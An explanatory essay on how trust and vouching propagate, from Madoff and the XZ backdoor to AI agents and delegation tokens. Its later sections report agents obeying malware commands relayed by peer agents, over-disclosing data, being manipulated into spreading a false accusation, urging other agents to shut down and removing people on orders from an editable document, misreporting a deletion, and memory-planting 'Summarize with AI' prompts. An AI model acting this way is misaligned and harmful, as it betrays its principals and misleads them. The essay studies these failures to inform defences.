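Warning signs are easy to find in hindsight, so the best evidence comes from people who noticed them at the time. Kotz found that numerous private firms with no legal power to demand information had made basic checks on Madoff and decided against investing. They doubted that such a common strategy could earn his returns, and they found no sign of anyone on the other side of the enormous volume of options trades he claimed to make.

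Investors whom Fairfield approached might not have heard of these refusals. Ben's agent is in the same position when the bookkeeper shows it one vouch and doesn't mention the introducers that turned it down. Two articles in 2001 made some of the doubts public. Others went only to the SEC, such as those in a 2005 complaint that listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

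A feeder fund could also have compared its own statements with published market data. Hirsch did this with Fairfield's records and found evidence from as early as 1997 that no trading was taking place. Some reported trades were larger than the whole market's volume, and others were at prices outside the day's range. Hirsch worked for the trustee and had the benefit of hindsight, but nobody needs hindsight to see that a trade can't be larger than the entire market. In June 2008, Berman warned Fairfield about several unusual transactions that did not fit Madoff's strategy.

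The most useful check, and one of the simplest, was to confirm trades with an independent third party. Kotz's experts considered this critical, and the SEC came close to doing it several times. In 1992 it wanted records from the central depository for securities but got them from Madoff instead. Years later, examiners drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it. An SEC official did ask a financial institution about trades for some of the feeder funds. The institution replied that there had been no activity in Madoff's account, and the official did nothing further.

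In 1992, the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the associate's customers got their money back. The repayment would have looked like good news at the time. Kotz says the agency seems not to have considered that Madoff could have taken the money from his other clients. According to the trustee, many of the repaid customers then reinvested with Madoff.

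An ordinary client who recommended Madoff to a friend could have made few of these checks. They could see that the returns were unusually steady, and could have asked who had confirmed that the assets existed. But only someone with access to large accounts and market data could have shown that the trades were impossible. Fairfield, which charged investors for its oversight, had that access.

### Innocent advisers also lost trust

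When Madoff's fraud came to light, firms that had invested with him lost the most. One of them, Ivy Asset Management, managed $14.3 billion in 2007 and $206 million by 2011, although it had lost just $236 million with Madoff. To find out what happened to advisers who had no part in the fraud, Gurun and colleagues excluded every firm that had allegedly invested with him, which left 3,951 advisers.

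Researchers used a court's list of Madoff's clients to locate the victims, then compared advisers in areas with many victims to advisers in areas with few, before and after the fraud came to light. Advisers with victims near their offices lost about 6.7% of the assets they managed, relative to the others. A second measure counted victims per person in the states where an adviser had clients. Advisers one standard deviation higher on this measure lost 4.9%.

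Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew about $363 billion because of the fraud. The direct victims' losses could account for less than 5% of this, so most of the money must have belonged to people whom Madoff had not robbed. The dollar total is less certain than the percentages, because it comes from applying one estimated effect to every adviser's assets. Other versions of the calculation gave between $318 billion and $430 billion.

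The more exposed advisers were also over 40% more likely to go out of business, although only about 3% of all advisers did so over two years. Bank deposits rose by about 4% in areas with more victims, and at least 27% of the withdrawn money went into banks. The withdrawals had not reversed four years later.

The financial crisis happened at the same time, and Madoff's victims tended to be older and wealthier than average, so their neighbours might have moved their money anyway. But when Gurun and colleagues matched advisers in areas of similar age, wealth and religious make-up, the effect was slightly larger. Exposed and unexposed advisers had also grown at similar rates before the fraud came to light, which makes another cause less likely.

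Distrust seems to have spread much as trust had. The withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles. Gurun and colleagues think distrust spread through personal ties more than through news coverage, though local newspapers may also have covered the fraud more heavily where there were more victims.

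Clients may not have distrusted the right advisers. An adviser can steal a client's assets far more easily if it holds them itself, as Madoff's firm did. Yet advisers that held their clients' assets did not lose significantly more than others, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not understand why it matters who holds the assets. Advisers that also helped with financial planning lost almost nothing, probably because clients knew and trusted them. That trust may well have been deserved, but familiarity had also drawn many victims to Madoff.

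### Invented supporters in the XZ attack

Madoff's introducers were real people and firms, but the attacker who took over XZ seems to have invented supporters. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened. Lasse Collin maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements.

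The following April, three days after another contribution from Tan, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained another version of the program. Collin apologised, and later explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Ens expressed sympathy, then asked Collin why he did not "pass on maintainership for XZ for C".

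By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By December Tan could change the program's code directly. In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, another Linux system, when the developer Andres Freund discovered it in late March.

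The supporters mainly made Collin feel that he had to hand over control to somebody, and Tan was the obvious candidate. They said little about whether Tan was honest or competent. Fake identities can therefore do harm without raising anyone's trust score. Collin trusted Tan because he had seen Tan do good work for months, and a limit on trust from strangers would not have changed that. But the good work was like the early payments in a Ponzi scheme, since an honest volunteer and a patient attacker would both have done it.

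Collin then became an honest introducer himself. He listed Tan as a maintainer on the project's page, and days before the attack was discovered he asked the Linux kernel developers to name them both as maintainers of the kernel's XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm. If the attack had gone unnoticed for longer, Collin's introduction could have helped Tan offer changes to the kernel.

*XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the people pressing Collin had never appeared on the project's mailing list before. Collin could have noticed this at the time. It is a weak sign on its own, because ordinary users may also write to a project for the first time when something annoys them. It was more suspicious that several newcomers wanted the same change of control. They gave Collin no evidence about Tan, so he could have ignored their complaints and asked a developer he already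 knew to look into Tan's background.

Other signs emerged only later. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, and were never used on the mailing list again. In 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed what looked like a speed improvement to the program. The change provided a hook for the backdoor, and the same account returned in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the infected version.

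One sign was public from the start. In 2021 the account that became Jia Tan had replaced a function in a different project, libarchive, with a less secure one. Nobody noticed, and Collin would have had to examine Tan's work elsewhere to find it.

### Fraud against referral rewards

Some fraudsters only want the reward for making a recommendation, so they don't need anybody to believe it. In February 2022 PayPal disclosed that it had found 4.5 million accounts it believed people had created illegitimately to exploit its incentive programmes. Companies offer such incentives to attract customers, but an account opened for the reward may have no real customer behind it.

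Referral rewards are especially easy to exploit because one person can be both the referrer and the newcomer. Suppose a service pays $10 each to an existing user and the new user they introduce. A fraudster who opens 100 accounts, each of which refers the next, collects $1,980 from 99 introductions. The service could withhold the rewards until the newcomer spends some money, but the fraudster could spend it at an accomplice's shop.

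The company has to detect this fraud, since no honest introducer is involved. It may be able to see at the time that many accounts share a device or bank card. But it only learns later whether a newcomer keeps using the service, often after it has paid the reward.

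## What do AI agents do with claims that reach them through another agent?

People who pass on a false claim often believe it, as Madoff's satisfied clients did, but an AI agent can pass one on without anything like belief. Most agents run on a language model, a program that reads and produces text. The model receives everything as text, including instructions from the agent's principal, web pages and messages from other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. An agent can therefore treat a stranger's words as an order, even if another agent has only passed them along.

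Suppose Ana's agent tells Ben's agent that the bookkeeper is reliable and asks it to send her Ben's bank statements. Ben's agent could make three mistakes. It could obey, sending the statements just because another agent asked. It could believe the claim, recording the bookkeeper as reliable on the word of Ana's agent alone. Or it could repeat the claim as its own, telling Ben "The bookkeeper is reliable" without saying where it heard this. Each mistake can happen without the others, since an agent may send the statements without forming any view of the bookkeeper, or praise her to Ben without sending her anything.

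### Obeying another agent

Obedience is the easiest of the three to measure, because an agent either carries out a request or doesn't. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would install malware that gave an attacker control of the computer they ran on. They delivered the same harmful command to 17 language models in three ways. In the direct test, they gave the agent the text of an infected document. In the document test, they hid the command in a file that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. In the peer test, one agent read the infected file and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer.

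Seven models (41.2%) ran the malware in the direct test, nine (52.9%) in the document test and 14 (82.4%) in the peer test. The table groups the models by how they responded.

| Models | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and three others | Refused | Refused | Obeyed |
| Mistral Large, Mistral Small | Refused | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three others | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
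| Llama 3 8B | Obeyed | Refused | Obeyed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Obeyed | Obeyed | Refused |
| Qwen3 30B | Refused | Obeyed | Refused |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Eight models refused the direct request but obeyed a peer agent, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. (One table in the paper lists Llama 3 8B as obeying the direct request, and another lists it as refusing.) Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

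The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the instructions changed along with the sender. In the direct test, the researchers asked the agent to judge whether the text contained anything malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. In the peer test, the second agent got no such request. In its standing instructions, the researchers told it to work securely, but also that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. Some of the eight models may have obeyed because they had been told this was their job. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and change only who sent the command.

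The 82.4% is also the share of models that obeyed, not the chance that any one model will obey. It comes from the first version of the paper, published in July 2025. In a later version, which covers 18 models, the figure is 100%. The two versions cover different sets of models, so the increase is not evidence that agents became more obedient. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones.

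Whatever the right percentage, the peer test is an example of credibility laundering. The command began as hidden text in a file that an attacker had altered. The first agent passed it on as its own request, and the second agent had no record of where it came from. If the first agent had written "A file I was reading contains this command", the second would at least have had reason to be suspicious.

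An agent can pass on an attack without falling for it. *Breaking Agents* (2024) examines chains of agents, including one where an agent that reads data files supplies information to an agent that handles email. It concludes that an agent fairly robust against an attack can still spread it to more susceptible agents. If Ana's agent ignores a suspicious instruction in the bookkeeper's message but forwards the message unchanged, Ben's agent still has to deal with the instruction.

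### What agents give away when told to trust

Misplaced trust can do harm even when no one gives an order. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent reveals to another agent it has been set to trust. In each conversation, one agent held sensitive information and another needed some of it for a task. For example, a project manager's agent might ask what a team costs. The total payroll would answer this, so the agent that keeps the records should not add anyone's name or salary.

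The researchers set the record-keeper's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, including an office, a deep-sea expedition and a colony on Mars, and counted how often the record-keeper revealed more than the task required. The table gives the results for four models in the researchers' main software set-up.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
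|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

All four models revealed more as trust rose, but the size of the increase varied widely. Llama 3 8B revealed as little as GPT at the lowest trust setting and by far the most at the highest. The results also depended on the software used to coordinate the agents. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of conversations when one program coordinated the agents and in 38% when another did.

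Part of this effect was built into the experiment. The trust setting told the record-keeper how reliable its colleague was, but also changed how strictly the record-keeper refused requests and how much detail it gave. An agent with looser rules would be expected to disclose more, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from trust itself. The agents also never had to work out how far to trust anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vouch from a third party would have had the same effect.

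Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which higher trust also helps agents complete their tasks. This is plausible, but they give no separate evidence of the benefit. The success rates they quote for Llama 3 8B are identical to its over-disclosure rates, and the chart they cite for those success rates plots over-disclosure.

Record-keepers revealed too much in 41% of conversations with an unexpected or urgent request, but in only 20% of those with an impostor. The researchers think that open signs of an attack put the agents on guard, whereas a friendly colleague in a hurry did not. A dishonest subject who arrives with an introduction looks like the friendly colleague.

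Two defences reduced the problem. One divided the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added an agent to supervise the record-keeper. At the highest trust setting, dividing the information cut Llama 3 8B's rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a supervisor cut it to 36%. At the lowest setting, dividing the information raised the rate from 5% to 15%. The researchers attribute this increase to the extra messages the method requires, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure.

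Ben's agent can take a simpler precaution and share only the records the bookkeeper needs for her work. A vouch can raise its estimate of her reliability and give it a reason to hire her, but she doesn't need more records because of it, so the agent doesn't have to disclose more.

### Believing false credentials

Shopping agents offer a better test of belief because they have to choose between strangers who describe themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor and businesses' agents answer them. In one set of tests, a business tried to win customers with false awards and certifications, invented reviews and customer numbers, or frightening claims about its competitors. In two other versions, it hid instructions to the agents in its description. The researchers counted how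 many of three possible payments the dishonest business received.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, and the dishonest business typically got less than one payment out of three. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, hidden instructions often diverted every payment. False credentials and false claims of popularity also won extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the two smallest of these models whose size is public.

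This suggests that stronger models have become harder to fool with a false credential. Newer models aren't always harder to fool, though. GPT-OSS-20B came out more than a year after GPT-4o and was at least as easy to deceive. An agent that deals with many strangers will meet some that run on small, cheap models, and a dishonest subject can look for the weakest of these agents to introduce it.

A false award is a forged vouch, since it attributes a good opinion to a third party who never gave it. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay, but they could not ask whoever grants an award whether it was genuine. They could resist only by giving the claim little weight. This was correct by the odds rule, because a bad restaurant can type the name of an award as easily as a good one. But the tests compared false credentials only with no credentials, not with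 real ones, so an agent that ignored every award would have done well even though it would also ignore awards that restaurants had earned.

Even agents that resisted false credentials didn't always compare their options carefully. In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims well, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. If Ben's agent behaved like this, a dishonest bookkeeper could win the job by replying before her rivals, even if her reference was no better than theirs.

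### Two agents that confirmed each other's mistake

The experiments so far used short, scripted encounters. Shapira and colleagues instead gave agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, control of a computer and access to Discord, a chat service. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The study reports a set of incidents, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Some attacks worked only after several attempts, and the researchers did not record every failure.

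In one incident, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the thief until Andy recovered the accounts. Both agents called this an attempt at manipulation and refused. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still himself, and accepted the reply of yes as proof.

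Doug and Mira were right about the email, but their check did not distinguish the real Andy from a thief who controlled his account. Either would have said yes, so the answer had a likelihood ratio of 1. The agents also congratulated each other on spotting the trick, although both relied on the same Discord account and would both have been wrong if a thief had taken it.

The agents also refused all other proof that the researcher offered, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that the sender would be choosing the evidence. The objection was fair, but it would leave an owner who really had lost his accounts with no way to regain his agents' trust. To settle the matter, the agents needed to reach somebody who didn't depend on those accounts, such as a colleague of Andy's by telephone. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often have no way to do this.

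### Useful advice between agents

Doug and Mira also showed why agents shouldn't ignore one another. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. The two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Although nobody had told them to compare notes about the researcher, Doug noticed that they had received the same request and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira reviewed what had happened, agreed, and decided to refuse such requests in future.

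Mira had good grounds for accepting this warning because Doug described a pattern of requests that Mira could compare with the messages in its own records. Mira could not have done this with a bare statement that someone is dangerous.

In another exchange, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Doug's method had worked on its own computer but failed on Mira's, because Mira's had no web browser and the website blocked it as a suspected robot. Mira tried each suggestion, reported what went wrong and eventually found one that worked. Doug's advice was honest and came from first-hand experience, yet it was wrong for Mira, much as Christianson's mechanic was wrong for her customer's friend. The mistake did no harm because Mira could test the advice in seconds, whereas Ben's agent might not find out for months whether a bookkeeper was any good.

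First-hand reports from agents are not always accurate either. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, reported that it had deleted a secret, but the information was still easy to recover. Jøsang wants introducers to rely on their own experience, but an agent's account of that experience may need checking.

### Spreading an accusation

Doug's warning gave the researchers an idea for an attack in which someone starts a false warning about a person and agents spread it. After the two weeks ended, a researcher named Natalie posed as Ash's owner. She invented a man, told the agent he was trying to harm the owner and others, and asked it to warn everybody it could. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and some people beyond it. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

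Ash had not checked who was asking, whether the man existed or whether he was dangerous. An earlier test had shown how to impersonate the owner. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name, and all the later harm depended on that mistake.

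The people who received the warning got it from Ash, an agent they knew, and not from the stranger who had made it up. Several of them contacted Natalie about it within minutes, so at least some recipients looked for confirmation before they acted. An agent that received the same email might not have checked, and could have passed it on to its own contacts.

In another failed attempt to spread a harmful message, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake technical notice on Moltbook, with coded instructions for every agent that read it to send its identifying details to an outside address. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal information and refused to publish the notice. It refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in a picture, and it dismissed more than a dozen messages with official-looking labels meant to give them special authority.

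The two incidents differed in the message, the supposed sender and perhaps the agent, so we can't tell which difference mattered. They are consistent with agents rejecting technical tricks but accepting plain requests from someone who seems to be their owner. Shapira and colleagues describe their tests as simple and not robust, and warn that a failed attack may succeed another time.

In a third incident, Ash vouched for a document that its co-author could edit at any time. The co-author, a researcher who did not own Ash, had suggested that they write a constitution for the chat server together, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added special days on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When reminded to consult the document, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

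Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the constitution was for, though neither the researcher nor the document had asked it to. If Jarvis had trusted the constitution because of Ash, that trust would have extended to whatever the researcher wrote there next. Ash could have avoided this by sending a copy of the text, which would have stayed the same. Anyone who recommends a website, an online profile or another agent faces a similar problem, because these can all change after the introduction.

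### Planting a vouch in an assistant's memory

Ash's accusation reached people as a message they could question, but a false claim is harder to notice when an assistant presents it as its own advice. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to make assistants do this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request. The visitor expects a summary, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it ahead of others.

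Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available. These figures cover only attempts, so they don't show how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later recommendations it changed. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, a stored entry can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, including health and finance, without the user knowing that the assistant's memory has changed.

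Suppose the bookkeeper puts a button of this kind on her website. Ben clicks on it in March to get a summary of her prices, and his assistant stores the instruction. In June he asks the assistant to suggest a bookkeeper, and it names her as a trusted choice. Ben will probably assume that it compared several candidates, but the bookkeeper wrote the recommendation herself and placed it in the assistant's memory.

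This recommendation is worthless as evidence, because the assistant would have named the bookkeeper whether she was good or bad. Ben can't see this because he judges the assistant by its other answers, which may be excellent. Each accurate answer gives him another reason to accept the planted recommendation.

The assistant makes all three mistakes here. It obeys an instruction because the instruction arrives as part of Ben's request, treats the company's opinion of itself as a fact, and months later repeats that opinion as its own. The last mistake causes most of the harm, because Ben would know how much weight to give the advice if the assistant said "This company's website asked me to recommend it".

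Planted vouches could also look like independent agreement. If Ana and Carlos clicked the same button, their assistants may recommend the bookkeeper too. All three recommendations would come from one line on the bookkeeper's website, but a check for fake identities wouldn't catch this because the assistants belong to three real people.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes an experiment named MINJA in which attackers used only ordinary queries to insert false entries into an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to the next. A test that ends with the conversation would miss a planted vouch, because the harm comes in a later session.

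Ben could still partly protect himself. He could look through what his assistant has stored, if it lets him, or ask why it recommends this bookkeeper and where it learned that. Asking works only if the assistant recorded the source along with the claim.

### Filtering messages, and what it costs

An agent could also try to stop bad messages before they have any effect. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called A-Trust. It examines a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences what the model does next. The researchers found that untrustworthy messages produce different patterns of attention from ordinary ones, and they trained a simple statistical program on more than 20,000 sample messages to recognise these patterns.

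The filter scores each message for six faults: false facts, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. It rejects the message if any score exceeds a set limit. In tests with small groups of agents, most of them running on Llama 3.1 8B, it caught between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages. GPT-4o, when asked to rate messages for the same faults, caught between 50% and 68%. A model's attention patterns seem to contain information about a message that a model doesn't use when asked to rate it.

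The A-Trust filter greatly reduced the harm from some attacks. In one test on physics questions, an attacker who altered messages between agents succeeded 94.6% of the time without the filter and 23.5% with it. The filter helped less against attacks that introduced subtle errors.

The filter also rejected 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when nobody was attacking. The agents therefore lost some useful information, and their error rates rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. The table in He et al. shows accuracy losses above 2% in half of the cases, although the paper says the loss was below 2% in all of them.

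Whether rejecting 8% of honest messages is acceptable depends on how many messages are malicious. Suppose Ben's agent receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are malicious, and a filter catches 80% of the malicious messages and rejects 8% of the honest ones. It would stop 80 of the 100 malicious messages and 792 of the 9,900 honest ones, or about ten honest messages for every malicious one. The other 20 malicious messages would still get through. If half of all messages were malicious, the same filter would stop ten malicious messages for every honest one.

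Ben's agent could reduce this drawback by checking a rejected message more closely instead of discarding it. The researchers' system already does something similar when it passes doubtful facts to a second model that can search the web.

The system can also examine an agent's messages over its 20 most recent tasks and remove the agent if more than 80% of them break the rules. In the tests, this identified every attacker and removed no honest agent. But these attackers misbehaved persistently. An attacker who, like Jia Tan, did useful work for two years before a single betrayal would stay far below the 80% limit.

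A filter of this kind would probably be less effective against a false vouch than against the errors in these tests. "This bookkeeper has filed every return on time" is relevant, clear, consistent and well written, so only its accuracy is in question, and a web search can't establish whether she filed Ana's returns. The filter could also block a message from an honest bookkeeper because she writes clumsily in a second language, and Ben's agent would never read it.

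## Can authority be passed down a chain without growing?

Software can establish whether Ana's agent may spend Ben's money, even though no message filter can establish whether the bookkeeper filed her returns on time. The authority to spend Ben's money exists only because Ben grants it, so if he signs a record of the grant, anyone who knows his public key can check exactly what he allowed.

A delegation chain is a series of parties, each acting on authority it received from the one before. Attenuation is the rule that each step may narrow that authority but never widen it. If Ben lets his agent read his bank statements for 2026, the agent can let his bookkeeper's agent read the statements for March 2026. It can't let her agent read those for 2025, because Ben never gave it access to them. A computer can check that March 2026 falls within 2026 without assessing the bookkeeper's honesty, which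 it has no similar way to confirm, however many people have vouched for her.

### The confused deputy

Authority can grow even when nobody grants too much of it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a case at a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, but the folder also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging notes. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

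Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to do what the customer asked. He proposed that customers give the compiler their own permission to write to a file along with the file's name. This customer had no permission for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written to it on the customer's behalf. Programmers use the term "capability" for a permission that one program can hand to another.

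Ben's agent could become a confused deputy too. It can read all of Ben's statements because he asked it to manage his finances. If the bookkeeper's agent asks for them and Ben's agent sends them, the bookkeeper gains access that Ben never gave her. Under Hardy's remedy, her agent would have to present a grant from Ben, and Ben's agent would fetch only the statements the grant covered.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, warns that outsiders can trick an AI agent that holds valid credentials in this way. The risk is greater than it was for the compiler, because an agent may treat a stranger's words as an order. The paper recommends giving agents access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task, with a person's approval where necessary. This limits the harm, but an agent can still misuse its access during the task.

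### Recording who acts for whom

Many services control access with OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The program gets a token, a piece of data it sends to the service with each request. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes the risk when an agent uses its principal's own token. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list, the company's records show an employee exporting it, with no sign that a machine was involved.

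An extension from 2020, RFC 8693, can fix this. A server exchanges the person's token for a new one. Its "sub" field identifies the person represented, such as Ben, and its "act" field identifies the acting party, such as Ben's agent. If Ben's agent passes the job to another agent, the next token can list both agents in order.

That list is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't restrict anyone. RFC 8693 tells services to decide access from the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It also leaves the server to decide what the new token permits. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, objects that the rule against widening authority often depends on the issuer's own policy. A company that receives such a token has to trust that the issuer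 followed the rule.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

With some tokens, the recipient can check the rule for itself. A macaroon, which researchers introduced in 2014, is a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which no holder can remove them. Suppose Ben's bank gives his agent a macaroon, and the agent wants to pass on a smaller permission:

s₀ = HMAC(K, the token's identifier)

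s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $200")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 20 December")

HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can work out the key. K is a secret key that only the bank knows. The bank calculates s₀, and Ben's agent calculates s₁ and s₂ without contacting the bank. Ben's agent then passes on the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. When the bank receives these, it repeats the calculation from K and checks that it gets s₂. The bookkeeper's agent can add a third restriction in the same way, but to remove the $200 limit it would need s₀, which Ben's agent did not pass on.

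*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) points out that checking a macaroon may require a shared secret or an online query. This suits a bank that checks its own tokens, but another company couldn't check them without K. A newer kind of token, the Biscuit, uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify it offline.

Kuri's own system, also called Vouchsafe, records each grant as a separate signed statement that lists the permitted actions. The recipient first decides how much it would let the first signer authorise, then keeps only what every statement in the chain allows:

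authority of the chain = recipient's limit for the first signer ∩ grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both", so another grant can shrink the result or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. The recipient also never combines permissions from different chains. If one chain lets an agent read Ben's statements and another lets it pay his bills, a request that needs both permissions fails.

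An attacker therefore can't use 20 fake identities to increase authority, as they could with trust scores. In Vouchsafe, the attacker could create 20 fake agents and have each sign a grant, but none could pass on more authority than it had received.

### A limit, a date and a withdrawal

Suppose Ben lets his agent spend money on his accounts. His agent passes part of the budget to the bookkeeper's agent, which uses a third agent to buy software. Each grant has a spending limit and an expiry date.

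| Grant | Limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Ben to his agent | $500 | 31 December |
| Ben's agent to the bookkeeper's agent | $200 | 20 December |
| The bookkeeper's agent to the purchasing agent | $300 | 15 December |
| Whole chain | $200 | 15 December |

Ben's bank takes the smallest limit and the earliest date, so the purchasing agent may spend up to $200 until 15 December. The bookkeeper's agent wrote $300 in the last grant, but it could pass on only $200. The bank has to compare these limits as numbers. Vouchsafe compares lists of labels, and "up to $500" and "up to $200" are different labels, so a literal comparison would leave the purchasing agent with no authority.

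On 10 December, Ben's agent learns that the bookkeeper has been overcharging and withdraws its grant. The purchasing agent still has a signed grant from the bookkeeper's agent, but that grant depends on the one that was withdrawn. If the purchasing agent tries to pay for something on 12 December, the bank refuses if it has received the withdrawal. Otherwise it accepts, because every signature it can see is still valid. On 16 December it refuses in either case.

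The purchasing agent has no reason to show the bank a withdrawal that cancels its authority, just as the bookkeeper had no reason to mention the introducers that turned her down. Kuri acknowledges that anyone who can block or delay a withdrawal can keep a cancelled grant working. Ben's agent should therefore send the withdrawal directly to the bank.

An expiry date limits the damage if the message gets lost. If grants lasted one day, the purchasing agent could misuse a cancelled grant for a day at most. But Ben's agent would have to renew the grant every morning, and legitimate work would stop whenever Ben's agent was offline. Vouchsafe lets each application decide whether to enforce expiry dates, and an application that ignored them would depend entirely on withdrawals.

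In Vouchsafe, only the party that made a grant can withdraw it, so Ben can't cancel just the bookkeeper's grant to the purchasing agent. He can cancel his own grant to his agent, but that would also stop every other payment the agent makes under it.

Money raises a further problem because limiting each payment doesn't limit the total. The purchasing agent could make ten payments of $200, each within its limit. Ben's agent could also give $200 to each of five agents. Every chain would pass the check because each grant is smaller than the original $500, but the grants would total $1,000, so authority would have grown.

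To prevent this, the bank has to keep a running total of every payment that traces back to Ben's first grant. The signed statements alone aren't enough. Kuri designed Vouchsafe so that the same statements always produce the same answer, which lets two recipients reach the same decision without talking to each other. With a budget, though, the answer has to change after each payment, so recipients that accept payments separately would have to share their totals.

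### Should the recipient of a grant be able to pass it on?

Ben might have wanted the bookkeeper's agent to do the buying itself. In the 1990s, the designers of SPKI, a system of certificates that grant permissions directly to cryptographic keys, argued about how to express such a preference. RFC 2693, the 1999 document that explains the theory behind SPKI, describes three camps.

One camp opposed any control over further delegation, because a ban doesn't work. A person who is forbidden to pass on a permission can still lend out their private key or make requests on somebody else's behalf. The bookkeeper's agent could likewise submit the purchasing agent's orders as its own. The bank would then know less than if it had allowed the delegation, because the purchasing agent would not appear in the record.

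Another camp wanted each grant to include a yes or no on whether the recipient could pass it on. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might authorise software makers to declare their own encryption products exportable. The department would want a legal agreement with each maker, so it would not want one maker to pass the permission to another.

The remaining camp wanted each grant to limit how many further steps it could be passed down, such as two. SPKI's original design worked this way, and PGP's trust signatures still specify a number of levels. The SPKI group dropped the limit because nobody could predict how many steps a job would need. A limit on depth also does little to stop a permission from spreading, since an agent allowed only one further step can still delegate to a thousand others. The group settled on a yes or no to further delegation. They accepted that people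 could get around a "no" by lending their private keys, but expected most to value their keys too much to do so.

That expectation is weaker for AI agents, because an agent can relay another's request without giving up its key, and relaying requests is an ordinary part of its work. A "no" may still be useful as an instruction to honest agents and as a basis for blame afterwards.

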